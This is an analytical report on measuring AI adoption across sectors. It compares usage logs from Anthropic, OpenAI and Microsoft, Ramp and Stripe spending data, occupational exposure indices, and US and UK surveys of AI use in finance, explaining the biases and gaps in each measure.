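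Automation dominated API use in November but had "decreased sharply" by February. One possible reason is the growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by then accounted for a large share of the sampled API traffic. Programmers often steer a coding agent as it works, whereas a program that sorts invoices may run without anyone watching. If so, automation's share fell because the mix of API users changed, and businesses need not have taken any work back from Claude. Claude Code also splits a coding job into many small calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task, so the shares don't measure hours of work or numbers of customers.

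### What changed in June 2026

Agents have made the number of conversations a less reliable measure of how much work AI does. Anthropic found that a typical chat producing a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while a typical Claude Code session producing one took a single human prompt.

The June 2026 version of the index therefore added a classifier that sorts conversations by what they produced, using more than 30 categories such as explanations, reports and apps. It also replaced the one-week samples with small daily samples. Anthropic now releases separate monthly data for the API and for Claude conversations, which combine chat with Cowork, another of its agent products.

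Daily sampling removes one source of error, the timing of the sample. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have overstated how much people use Claude for tax work. Likewise, Anthropic attributes part of February's fall in coursework to students being on winter break.

### ChatGPT and Copilot

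OpenAI's best-known usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), covers consumer accounts, so it leaves out all API traffic and the accounts that banks and hospitals buy for their staff. By 2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53%. (Goldschlag's summary mistakenly gives these as the shares for work.) OpenAI's December 2025 report on enterprise customers compares industries, but only among organizations that pay OpenAI.

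Tomlinson and other Microsoft researchers (2025) studied conversations with Bing Copilot, a public chatbot, to identify the work activities involved and score how well AI could help with different occupations. The sample leaves out the Copilot built into Microsoft's office software, which a government department is more likely to use. Microsoft's diffusion reports estimate the share of working-age people in each country who use AI, so they don't show how use differs between industries.

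| Source | What it counts | Customers' industries? | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp AI Index | Businesses that pay for AI | Yes, as predicted by Ramp's software | Free tools, AI inside other software, firms that don't use Ramp |
| Anthropic, API | Calls sorted by task | No | Cloud resellers, other companies' models |
| Anthropic, Claude.ai | Conversations sorted by task | No | Other companies' chatbots |
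| OpenAI, ChatGPT study | Messages sorted by purpose | No | Business accounts, API |
| OpenAI, enterprise report | Use by paying organizations | Yes | Free and personal accounts, other companies' models |
| Microsoft, Copilot study | Conversations sorted by work activity | No | Copilot in office software |
| Microsoft, diffusion reports | People who use AI, by country | No | Differences between industries |

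### Why API data can't give a sector's adoption rate

API usage data are grouped by task rather than by the user's industry, so finance tasks are an imperfect measure of AI use by financial firms. Automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled its share of API traffic in the three months to February 2026. In Anthropic's June data, however, quantitative trading is among the Claude Code uses that grow most on weekends, when stock exchanges are closed. Some of this is probably hobbyists building trading programs at home. The finance category also leaves out some work done at financial firms. Repairs to a bank's payment system, for example, count as computer tasks, as does engineering work at a game studio.

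Sorting API customers by industry would help, but many of them sell software to organizations in other industries. Suppose a startup uses Claude to turn doctors' speech into clinical notes for 400 clinics. Anthropic would have one customer, a software company, but a Claude failure would disrupt healthcare.

The first-party API data also exclude calls to Claude made through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. Large banks and government agencies often already have cloud contracts and security approvals, so they have good reason to buy AI this way. The data may therefore undercount the sectors where a failure would do the most harm. They also don't identify government customers, and a model running on a closed government network wouldn't send its traffic through Anthropic's ordinary API.

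A study's results can depend heavily on which usage logs it draws on. Yin and Ogut (2026) estimated how employment changed after ChatGPT's release in occupations where AI seemed more useful, using platform logs to score usefulness. Switching only the platform changed the estimate by a factor of 1.9. One vendor's consumer and enterprise logs gave estimates with opposite signs. Adjusting for the actual mix of occupations in the US workforce shrank the estimates by 42% to 93%.

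Anthropic's users differ from the wider workforce. People in computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30% of respondents to its 2026 user survey, compared with 4% of American workers. An occupation can rank high in the usage logs because AI suits its work or because its members like Claude, and usage shares don't separate the two reasons.

To get around the industry problem, Goldschlag suggests that AI companies could share information about their business customers with statistical agencies, which would match it to official records under existing privacy rules. This would still miss the 400 clinics, but it would link purchases to firms whose industry and size are already on record. For now, outsiders mostly depend on what AI companies decide to publish. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that labs' analyses often answer the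 labs' own questions. It describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, though Anthropic still collected the data.

### When prices fall, spending hides growth

In September 2026, the median firm paying for AI through Ramp spent $15.70 per employee per month. Among the top 1% of paying firms, the median was $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains Ramp's new focus on intensity by saying that the share of businesses using AI is rapidly approaching 100%. That seems premature, since 44% of Ramp's customers made no AI payment that Ramp could find in September.

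Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of payers. Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, tracked payments to nearly 20,000 AI businesses that use the payments company Stripe. These payments rose 103% in the year to November 8, 2026, after an adjustment to keep any single company from dominating the figure, while Ramp's adoption rate rose by a little over a quarter in the year to September.

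Even that understates the growth in use if AI is getting cheaper. If $S$ is spending, $P$ the price and $Q$ the quantity of AI bought, then between two dates

$$\frac{Q_1}{Q_0}=\frac{S_1/S_0}{P_1/P_0}$$

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a hospital with a flat AI budget could process about 13 times as many letters after a year, at the same quality.

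Most firms spend part of the savings on better models, though, so the average price they pay falls more slowly than the price of a given quality. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put the price per million tokens at $1.15 at its March peak and $0.68 about six months later, which is roughly a threefold decline per year. At that rate, a flat budget would buy about three times as many tokens after a year, some from models that can do harder work.

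A supervisor who looked only at spending would have missed most of the growth in AI use in October. Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by businesses on Ramp rose 1.65% that month. Among the smaller group whose token use Ramp tracks, spending was 8.9% higher in the week ending October 23 than four weeks earlier, while token use was 37.1% higher.

Recent spending figures also change as late bills arrive. Ramp first reported that monthly spending at the top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205 per employee. Its later tables show $8,568 for August, higher than the July figure used in that comparison, so the reported fall may have been due entirely to missing invoices.

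### Tokens on Sundays and hours worked by agents

Usage records can roughly show how much AI runs without people. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) looked at weekends, when agents could keep working but most employees don't. Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its share of ordinary card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

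That is reasonable for the average token, but a falling share doesn't mean that Sunday use fell. If total weekly use grew by more than 56% over the period, Sunday use grew too. The average token also isn't what matters most in a critical sector, where a fraud filter or a sepsis alert has to work every Sunday even though it may use few tokens, or none if it is an older predictive model.

Anthropic's own study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Unlike an adoption rate, this ratio has no upper limit. But a faster model would lower it by finishing the same job in fewer hours. Anthropic is also very far from a typical employer.

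Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. A bank or a benefits office could make the same estimate for its own staff to see how much of its AI's work people have time to check.

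## How much of each sector's work could AI do, and how much does it do?

Usage logs record only the work people already use AI for. Exposure studies rate what AI could do, so they can score a whole sector even if nobody in it uses AI. Several current exposure scores, including Anthropic's, build on ratings that GPT-4 and a team mostly from OpenAI made in 2023.

### How people and GPT-4 rated 19,265 tasks

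*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O*NET, the Labor Department database that Anthropic also uses. It counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs to do it, with no loss of quality. Raters chose among three categories.

| Category | What the raters judged |
|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | A language model saves less than half the time, or makes the result worse |
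| E1, direct exposure | A chatbot such as ChatGPT saves at least half the time by itself |
| E2, exposure with tools | A chatbot alone doesn't save half the time, but someone could build software on top of it that would |

The human raters were the researchers themselves and annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's earlier models. They mostly rated broad work activities, usually without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to. An early version of GPT-4 then rated every task.

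From these ratings the researchers computed three scores for each occupation. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the shares of its tasks in those two categories, with core tasks counting double, then

$$\alpha = E_1, \qquad \beta = E_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_2, \qquad \zeta = E_1 + E_2$$

The average occupation had an $\alpha$ of 0.14 in both the human and the GPT-4 ratings. Its $\beta$ was 0.30 in the human ratings and 0.34 in GPT-4's, and its $\zeta$ was 0.46 and 0.55 respectively. By these estimates, AI could speed up anywhere from a seventh of the average job to about half of it, depending on how much weight one gives to software that might not exist yet.

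People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 in 81% of cases. But both put only about 15% of tasks in E1, and two raters picking tasks at random at those rates would have agreed about 75% of the time. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when E1 and E2 were counted together, which suggests that they broadly agreed on which tasks AI might ever help with but not on which ones it could already help with.

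### How far newer models have overtaken the ratings

The 2023 ratings are out of date because their instructions described a model that could read at most 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts. In *Who Counts as Exposed*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven open-weight models re-rate the O*NET tasks for a 2026 assistant that browses the web, plans its own steps and works inside email, documents and spreadsheets.

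In one of two runs, the models received little more than the occupation and the task. In the other, they also received news and research about what AI can do and facts about working conditions, and they had to split the task into parts and judge it by the part that takes most of the time.

| Ratings | Average task score ($\beta$) | US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 0.35 | 36.2 million |
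| Seven models, 2026, task description only | 0.47 | 69.0 million |
| Seven models, 2026, with evidence and a breakdown of the task | 0.31 | 39.0 million |

The two new runs differ from each other by more than either differs from the 2023 ratings, so the averages can't show how far AI has come. Someone who saw only the second row might conclude that AI had advanced sharply, while someone who saw only the third might conclude that the early ratings were exaggerated.

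A narrower, more helpful comparison counts only E1, which leaves out imagined software. On that measure, 5.5 million workers were in occupations above 0.5 by the 2023 ratings, and 13.9 million are by the new ratings with evidence. Even the higher figure is probably too low, because the seven raters are small models and, as Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge, may underrate what larger models can do.

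The changes also went both ways. Writing legal briefs and analyzing competitors' prices moved from E2 to E1, since an assistant can now do much of that work without special software. Explaining a blood test to a patient moved from E1 to E0, because most of the time is spent being with the patient. The 2023 raters had overestimated how much of such tasks AI could do.

When Mouchel and colleagues adjusted the new index toward observed Claude use, the existing gap between finance and healthcare widened. Business and financial occupations rose from 0.52 to 0.55, while healthcare practitioners had one of the largest falls of any group. The score for general pediatricians dropped from 0.48 to 0.05. Some of that drop may come from the adjustment method, which favors raters who give low scores to work that Claude's users don't do.

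### From occupations to a bank and a hospital

A sector's score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by how many people work in each. If $s_{jo}$ is the share of sector $j$'s employees who are in occupation $o$, and $e_o$ is that occupation's exposure, then

$$\text{exposure of sector } j = \sum_o s_{jo}\, e_o$$

The same sum works for a single employer. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

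| Employer | Staff | Share of jobs | Exposure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Tellers and call-center staff | 40% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| | Loan officers and analysts | 35% | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| | Software developers | 15% | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| | Guards and cleaners | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| | **Bank total** | 100% | | **0.54** |
| Hospital | Doctors and nurses | 50% | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| | Aides, porters and cleaners | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
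| | Clerks and billing staff | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| | **Hospital total** | 100% | | **0.30** |

The bank scores higher because more of its staff work at desks. Clerks and billing staff are a fifth of the hospital's employees but contribute two fifths of its score. If the hospital outsourced their work, its score would fall from 0.30 to about 0.23, although the hospital would depend on billing just as much as before.

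The weights are also based on jobs and time, not consequences. If checking drug doses takes 1% of a nurse's day, it adds at most 0.01 to the nurse's score, however many patients a wrong dose would harm.

Government agencies employ different mixes of workers, so the calculation gives very different results for a benefits office full of clerks and a fire department. It barely works for the armed forces, because these studies compare 22 occupational groups and leave out the official classification's 23rd, which covers military-specific jobs.

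### Anthropic's observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined the 2023 ratings with Anthropic's usage data from August and November 2025. Their measure, observed exposure, gives a task credit only if GPT-4 had rated it E1 or E2 and people had used Claude for it at work often enough. Mouchel and colleagues put that minimum at 100 uses, or about 0.0025% of the traffic. A task $t$ that passes both tests scores

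$$r_t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_t + P_t}{C_t + P_t}$$

where $C_t$ is the number of work conversations about it on Claude.ai, $A_t$ is the number of those in which the user left the task to Claude, and $P_t$ is the number of API calls. All other tasks score zero.

A task with 200 such conversations, half of them automated, and 200 API calls would score 0.875. A task that people only worked through together with Claude would score 0.5. Massenkoff and McCrory average these scores across each occupation's tasks, weighting each task by Claude's estimate of how long it takes, and then average across occupations, weighting each by employment.

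The formula treats every API call as automated, even when a programmer is steering Claude Code, so an update with 2026 data could exaggerate automation in computing. It also ignores volume once a task has passed the minimum, so a task with 100 uses can score as high as one with a million. Observed exposure of 33% in computing means that Claude is used for a good part of the listed computing tasks, not that it does a third of the work.

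Massenkoff and McCrory tried other ways of setting the minimum and the weights, and the ranking of occupations barely changed. Anthropic had tried a different adjustment in January 2026, weighting tasks by how often Claude succeeded at them. By that measure, Claude could handle large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects.

### The gap between theoretical and observed exposure

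Massenkoff and McCrory give both scores for computing occupations in their text and show the other groups in a chart. Yanatma's (2026) Euronews article, *How AI will reshape work*, gives many of the chart's values.

| Occupational group | Theoretical exposure | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 33% |
| Business and financial | 94.3% | 28.4% |
| Office and administrative | 90% | 34.3% |
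| Healthcare practitioners | 59.9% | – |
| Protective services | 31.6% | – |
| Healthcare support | 28.5% | – |

For computing, Yanatma gives 35.8% observed, slightly more than the paper's 33%. Yanatma gives no observed figures for the last three groups. The article's list of groups with relatively high observed exposure ends with education at 18.2%, so healthcare is presumably below that. Exposure varies widely between healthcare jobs. Medical record specialists, at 66.7%, are among the most exposed workers in any field, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude authorize drug refills, a task the 2023 ratings put in E1. They suggest that legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can keep use below what is possible.

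The theoretical figures look too high compared with other work that uses the same ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory give 0.94 for business and financial occupations and label it $\beta$, but Mouchel and colleagues give a $\beta$ of 0.52 for the same occupations. Different weights for tasks and occupations probably wouldn't explain so large a gap. More likely, the chart gives E2 tasks full credit instead of half and so shows $\zeta$, though neither paper confirms this. If 10% of the tasks were E1 and 84% were E2, $\beta$ would be 0.52 and $\zeta$ would be 0.94.

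If that is right, most of the 94% is work that needed extra software, according to the 2023 ratings. The gap for business and finance would be between 94% and 28% if such work is counted in full, or between 52% and 28% if it is counted at half.

Some of the gap between theoretical and observed exposure would remain however much people used Claude. If they used it for every feasible business task but always stayed involved, observed exposure would be 47%, half the theoretical 94%. The measure also excludes work done with ChatGPT, Gemini or a bank's own models. Observed exposure can never exceed the theoretical figure, because Massenkoff and McCrory give no credit for tasks rated E0, those judged out of AI's reach in 2023, even though these make up 3% of Claude's use. As AI takes on more of these tasks, the measure will exclude them until someone updates the ratings.

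### What users say AI could do

In a survey linked to usage data from May and June 2026, Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. They chose one of five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all". The average answers for each occupation were systematically higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. People in occupations with higher observed or theoretical exposure also tended to say that AI could do a larger share of their tasks.

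Anthropic infers that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for". The survey question doesn't quite support this, because it asked what AI could do, not what respondents used it for. An accountant might think AI could prepare a whole tax return but never use it to do so. Anthropic's other explanations are more convincing. The survey reached people who use AI more than their colleagues do, and nobody performs every task O*NET lists for their occupation.

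Workers with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than workers in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, they often mentioned judgment and knowledge of the situation, which a list of tasks may leave out.

### How well other indices agree

Felten, Raj and Seamans published their index in 2021, before ChatGPT. They didn't rate tasks. They linked documented AI capabilities to the human abilities that each occupation requires, such as reading comprehension. Newer indices still agree with theirs fairly well. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), which scores occupations by how far AI agents could take over their workflows, reports a rank correlation of 0.84 with it across 193 occupations. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two indices put occupations in exactly the same order.)

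*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that its model-rated index had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the index by Felten and colleagues, 0.75 with GPT-4's ratings from 2023, and only 0.31 with Webb's index, which compares the text of AI patents with job descriptions. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) also reports close agreement with the 2023 ratings but a negative correlation with the index by Felten and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with the other two studies.

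High correlations between exposure indices may mainly reflect the obvious difference between physical and other work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026) scores work by whether AI could learn it through reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding good results. Its scores correlate at 0.91 to 0.92 with the 2023 ratings across all tasks, but at only 0.38 to 0.43 when physical work is removed. Both indices rank a bank analyst as more exposed than a hospital porter, but they are much less consistent with each other on whether the analyst is more exposed than the bank's lawyer.

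Microsoft's applicability score is based on Copilot conversations, so it depends on who uses Copilot, just as observed exposure depends on who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut found that Copilot's users resemble the workforce more closely than Claude's do. When they adjusted for the mix of occupations, the estimated effect on employment shrank by 42% with Copilot data and 93% with Claude data, and only the Copilot result remained statistically significant.

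### Does exposure show where adoption will go?

Exposure scores don't measure actual AI use. Observed exposure comes closer, but it is still partly based on the 2023 ratings, so *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a study of working conditions, concludes that such a hybrid score "cannot serve as independent evidence of population adoption".

People also use AI for tasks with low exposure. Mouchel and colleagues matched 1,288 tasks for which Anthropic had recorded enough work use, and their adjusted index put 304 of them in E0, including documenting patients' medical histories in critical care. Claude can help a nurse with the writing without halving the time the whole task takes.

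The 2023 ratings leave out older predictive models, because the raters considered whether a language model would save a person time. A fraud filter that checks millions of card payments a day does work no employee could do, so it doesn't save any employee time on a listed task.

Exposure can be defended as a forecast of where people will use AI. Eloundou and colleagues chose a high threshold, halving the time a task takes, partly because they expected people to adopt AI first where it helped most. Later use has broadly followed their ratings. Tasks that GPT-4 rated E1 or E2 made up 56% of all tasks but 97% of the Claude use that Massenkoff and McCrory examined.

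Within those feasible tasks, the ratings were little help in predicting which ones people would use Claude for. Mouchel and colleagues compared tasks that had enough Claude use to count with tasks that didn't. Given one of each, someone using the 2023 score would correctly identify the task with enough use about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With the new ratings, they would be right 64% to 67% of the time. In 2023, a supervisor could have used the scores to predict that language models would spread through office work sooner than through bedside care, but not which office tasks people would hand over first.

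Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every 10 points of observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less job growth in an occupation through 2034. The 2023 ratings alone show no such relationship. But the finding compares one forecast with another, and both are about jobs rather than adoption. Yin and Ogut also found that the relationship shrinks by 45% when the usage data are adjusted to match the real mix of occupations.

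A better test would compare the 2023 scores with later growth in AI use across many sectors, using surveys that don't depend on any one AI company's customers. Finance leads healthcare in such surveys, which is consistent with the scores, but a ranking of only two sectors would be right half the time by chance.

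## How widely is AI used in finance?

Finance ranks at or near the top in most comparisons of AI use between industries, but estimates of how many financial firms use AI range from about a third to 99%. The lowest figure comes from the US Census Bureau and the highest from a company that sells software to banks. The most useful figures come from the UK's financial regulators, who also ask firms what their AI does, how much it decides by itself and who supplied it.

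### Firms, workers and payments in the US

In the round of the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) that ended on May 3, 2026, 33.9% of American finance and insurance firms reported using AI in a business function in the previous two weeks, compared with 19.8% of firms across all industries. The finance rate hadn't changed significantly since December. Allen shows that up to the end of 2025 it had grown faster than the rates in four other large industries, including professional services and health care.

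About 39% of finance firms expected to be using AI within six months, by early November. That forecast looks reasonable because the national rate rose by 5.2 points between May 3 and November 1, and the same rise in finance would bring its rate to 39.1%. If finance instead grew in proportion to the national rate, its rate would now be about 43%.

These rates count each firm equally, whatever its size, and the industry includes many insurance agents, mortgage brokers and financial advisers with a few staff. In the Census Bureau's supplement, very large firms in knowledge-intensive industries such as finance had rates of 50% to 60% last winter.

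Finance also ranks high in worker surveys and payment data. In the November 2025 RPS, finance and professional services had the highest rates of generative AI use at work among the five industries Allen compares. In Ramp's payment data, finance and insurance are close behind the information sector, which has had the highest adoption rate since 2023, according to the St. Louis Fed. Finance's rate is therefore probably above Ramp's overall rate of 55.9%.

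Neither source covers much of finance's older, predictive AI, such as fraud models that banks trained themselves.

### The UK regulators' survey

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, have surveyed firms about AI since 2019. Their fourth survey, in July 2026, was voluntary and covered machine learning, generative AI and agents (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*).

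DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that answered used AI. The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution that the survey rounds differed in scope and who responded, which limits comparison.

In the previous round, reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 95% of the 19 insurers and 94% of the 18 international banks used AI, compared with about 66% of the other 81 respondents, 50 of which were UK banks and building societies. A change in the mix of these groups could explain the whole rise from 75% to 86% only if insurers and international banks had grown from 31% of respondents to about 70%. That seems unlikely, so some of the rise is probably real, unless the firms that volunteered within each group this time were keener on AI.

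If firms keen on AI are more likely to respond, they can skew the estimated level of use as well as the trend. No firm had to answer, and one that doesn't use AI has little reason to complete a survey about it. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part.

Financial market infrastructure firms, a group that includes exchanges and payment companies, had the lowest rate of AI use in 2024, at 57%. That figure is based on few answers, because this group and two others gave only 31 responses in total. A more reliable low rate would be reassuring, since many other firms depend on this group.

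### Where statistics ends and AI begins

A bank deciding on a loan wants to know the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. For decades lenders have estimated this with a formula called logistic regression:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of default, the $x$ values are facts about the applicant, such as income and missed payments, and the $b$ values are weights that a statistician fits to past loans. The bank turns down applicants whose $p$ is above some cutoff.

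Gradient boosting does the same job with many small decision trees. The first tree makes a crude prediction, and each later tree predicts the errors that the earlier ones left. After $m$ trees, the score for an applicant with characteristics $x$ is

$$F_m(x)=F_{m-1}(x)+\eta\,h_m(x)$$

where $h_m$ is the newest tree and $\eta$ is a small number that keeps any single tree from counting for too much. Boosting can find combinations that the older formula misses unless someone writes them in. A short job history, for example, might matter only for applicants with large debts.

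The Bank of England's UK survey defined AI broadly enough to include systems for tasks "which previously required human intelligence", which would cover deciding on a loan. Gradient boosting, which most people in the business would call machine learning, made up 32% of all the applications that firms reported in 2024, compared with 10% for transformers, the design behind chatbots. Firms also reported linear models, which insurers use to set premiums. People in the business disagree about whether logistic regression, which belongs to this family, is machine learning. The 75% could therefore include firms that used only a pricing formula dating from the 1990s.

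An American lender that uses the same formula, or even a credit-scoring model built with boosting, could easily tell the Census Bureau that it doesn't use AI, because whoever fills in the form may think of the score as ordinary loan software. The UK questionnaire asks firms to count their applications area by area, so they are more likely to report a model they would otherwise forget.

A lender that has long used predictive models can still look like a beginner in a survey about generative AI. Chronicle.lu's *ALFI Survey Finds 97% Use Generative AI, Only 19% Advanced* (2026) reports that 97% of respondents to a survey by the Association of the Luxembourg Fund Industry used generative AI, but only 19% were at an advanced stage.

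Predictive models have a long history in finance, but mostly at large banks. In 2024, the median firm among the UK respondents had nine AI applications, compared with 39 at large UK banks and 49 at large international ones. Only 33% of respondents used AI to detect fraud, though some smaller firms may get fraud checks from their card processor and not think of them as their own AI.

Generative AI made up 56% of the systems UK firms reported in 2026. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models that generative AI is built on, made up 17%. Worldwide, financial firms now report wider use of generative AI and agents than of supervised learning, the method behind most credit scores, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The report suggests this may be because ready-made products are easier to adopt. Consistent with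 this, 53% of the firms spend less than $100,000 a year on AI, yet still report high maturity in generative AI and agents.

Such self-assessments need careful interpretation. In the Cambridge report, firms in emerging economies are further along in deployment than firms in rich countries. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey that found the opposite, with firms with mature AI most likely to be in advanced economies. That survey put adoption at around 80%, with a wide gap between firms that were experimenting with AI and those using it throughout the institution. A small lender that gives a chatbot to all 20 of its staff might honestly describe itself as transformed by AI, while a global bank with hundreds of models might say it is still scaling up.

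### Fewer than one system in ten is highly material

The UK regulators ask firms to rate the materiality of each application, meaning its impact on the business. Firms can consider factors such as how much money or how many customers a model affects, how important it is for decisions, and how it could affect the firm's solvency. These ratings come closer to measuring reliance than an adoption rate does.

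| UK regulators' survey | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that answered | – | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Systems rated high materiality | – | 16% | 7% |
| Systems from outside suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems from outside suppliers | – | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest cloud suppliers' share of those reported | above 73% | 73% | 79% |

Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, points out that the share of systems that firms rate as highly material has more than halved, but the number of such systems went up. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled, while the number of respondents rose by two thirds. Firms have added many systems that they consider unimportant, and operations and IT now account for about 31% of all systems, up from 22%.

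The 7% share of high-materiality systems depends heavily on how a few large firms count their systems. Ten firms reported 43% of all systems, while almost half of firms reported ten or fewer. If one big bank lists each department's writing assistant as a separate system, the high-materiality share falls even if the bank's loan-approval models have not changed.

Each firm also judges materiality by its own risk. Every bank that uses a coding assistant may rate it as low materiality because each could manage without it for a week. If 100 banks used the same assistant and it introduced the same security flaw into their software, the ratings would not reflect that shared risk.

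### How much AI acts without a person

In 2024, UK firms reported that 55% of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making. Firms had designed 24% to make a range of decisions alone but bring in a person for critical or unclear cases. The Bank of England's wording doesn't make clear whether this is 24% of all applications or of the 55%. Only 2% of applications were fully autonomous.

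In the 2026 results, 2% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, or about two firms, had deployed agents that can start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement. The older 2% is a share of applications rather than firms, so comparing the two figures can't show whether autonomy has grown.

| What firms' AI agents do | Share of the 105 firms, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
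| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The headline figure that 80% of firms have deployed agents also excludes the 91 firms that didn't complete the full form. If none of those firms had agents, the rate among all respondents would be 43%. The true rate is somewhere between the two, probably closer to 80% if those firms mainly lacked time and closer to 43% if they had little AI to describe.

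Firms mostly use agents for office productivity and coding. About 16% use them to communicate with customers automatically, or 34% including planned deployments. Executing trades, initiating payments and approving outcomes for customers are rarer uses, each at 9% or less even including plans for the coming year, DIGIT reports.

These low figures cover only agents, so they measure how far firms trust a new kind of AI with decisions. They leave out fraud models and other predictive AI that already act without anyone's approval. The 2024 question about automated decisions also covered those older systems, so it better indicates how much AI already runs without people.

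### Who supplies it

Outside suppliers have gained most ground in the systems that matter most. In 2024, firms rated 16% of supplied systems as highly material, the same share as for all systems. In 2026, the published shares imply different rates for supplied systems (left) and systems that firms built themselves (right):

$$\frac{0.53\times 7\%}{0.39}\approx 9.5\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.47\times 7\%}{0.61}\approx 5.4\%$$

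Systems from suppliers are now nearly twice as likely as those built in-house to be highly material. Suppliers' share of high-materiality systems rose from 35% to 53%, and because the total number of such systems also rose, the number from suppliers must have grown by at least half. Some of that growth reflects the larger number of respondents, but that alone can't explain the rise in share.

Firms know less about the AI they buy than the AI they build. In 2026, 77% reported deep knowledge of AI they had developed themselves, but only 24% reported it for AI from outside suppliers, according to Wraight. For supplied AI, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts, and 54% had difficulty applying their usual model checks. This matters for substitutability, because a bank that doesn't know what a model does will struggle to say what could replace it.

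According to regulators' figures, provider concentration is much higher for cloud services than for models or data. In 2024, the three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers. The share for models was 18% in 2022, before large language models made it common to rent a model from a few specialist companies. In 2026, the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of reported relationships.

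These percentages measure how often firms name a supplier, not how much work it does for them. If ten banks each use one of the three big cloud companies and one small one, the big three have half of the relationships. If each bank then adds a second big company as a backup, the big three's share rises to two thirds. The measure now shows more concentration, even though every bank can better survive losing one supplier.

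The same method can also hide concentration. If thirty software companies each sold banks a different product built on the same language model, the banks would name thirty suppliers. UK firms seemed aware of this in 2024, when they listed embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow fastest. In 2026, 40% rated dependence on critical suppliers a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within three years.

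### From 34% to 99%

The highest figure comes from a 2026 survey by Finastra, which found that 99% of UK financial firms use AI, as Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* reports. Finastra sells software to these firms, so it has an interest in a high number and probably has easier access to firms that like new software.

| Estimate | Firms covered | What counted | Adoption rate |
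|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, to May 3, 2026 | US finance and insurance firms of every size | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 33.9% |
| BTOS supplement, winter 2025–26 | Very large US firms in industries such as finance | AI in a business function | 50–60% |
| UK regulators, July 2026 | 196 volunteers | AI, including predictive models | 86% |
| Luxembourg fund association, November 2026 | Fund industry | Generative AI only | 97% |
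| Finastra, 2026 | UK financial firms | AI | 99% |

The two official figures, 33.9% in the US and 86% in the UK, are 52 points apart. Firm size can explain 16 to 26 of those points if the UK respondents resembled very large American firms. Many reported ten or fewer systems, so they probably weren't that similar, and size may explain less. Growth in AI use since last winter might explain a few more points. Other factors must account for at least 20 points, and perhaps more than 35, including differences between the two countries and greater enthusiasm for AI among firms that volunteered to respond.

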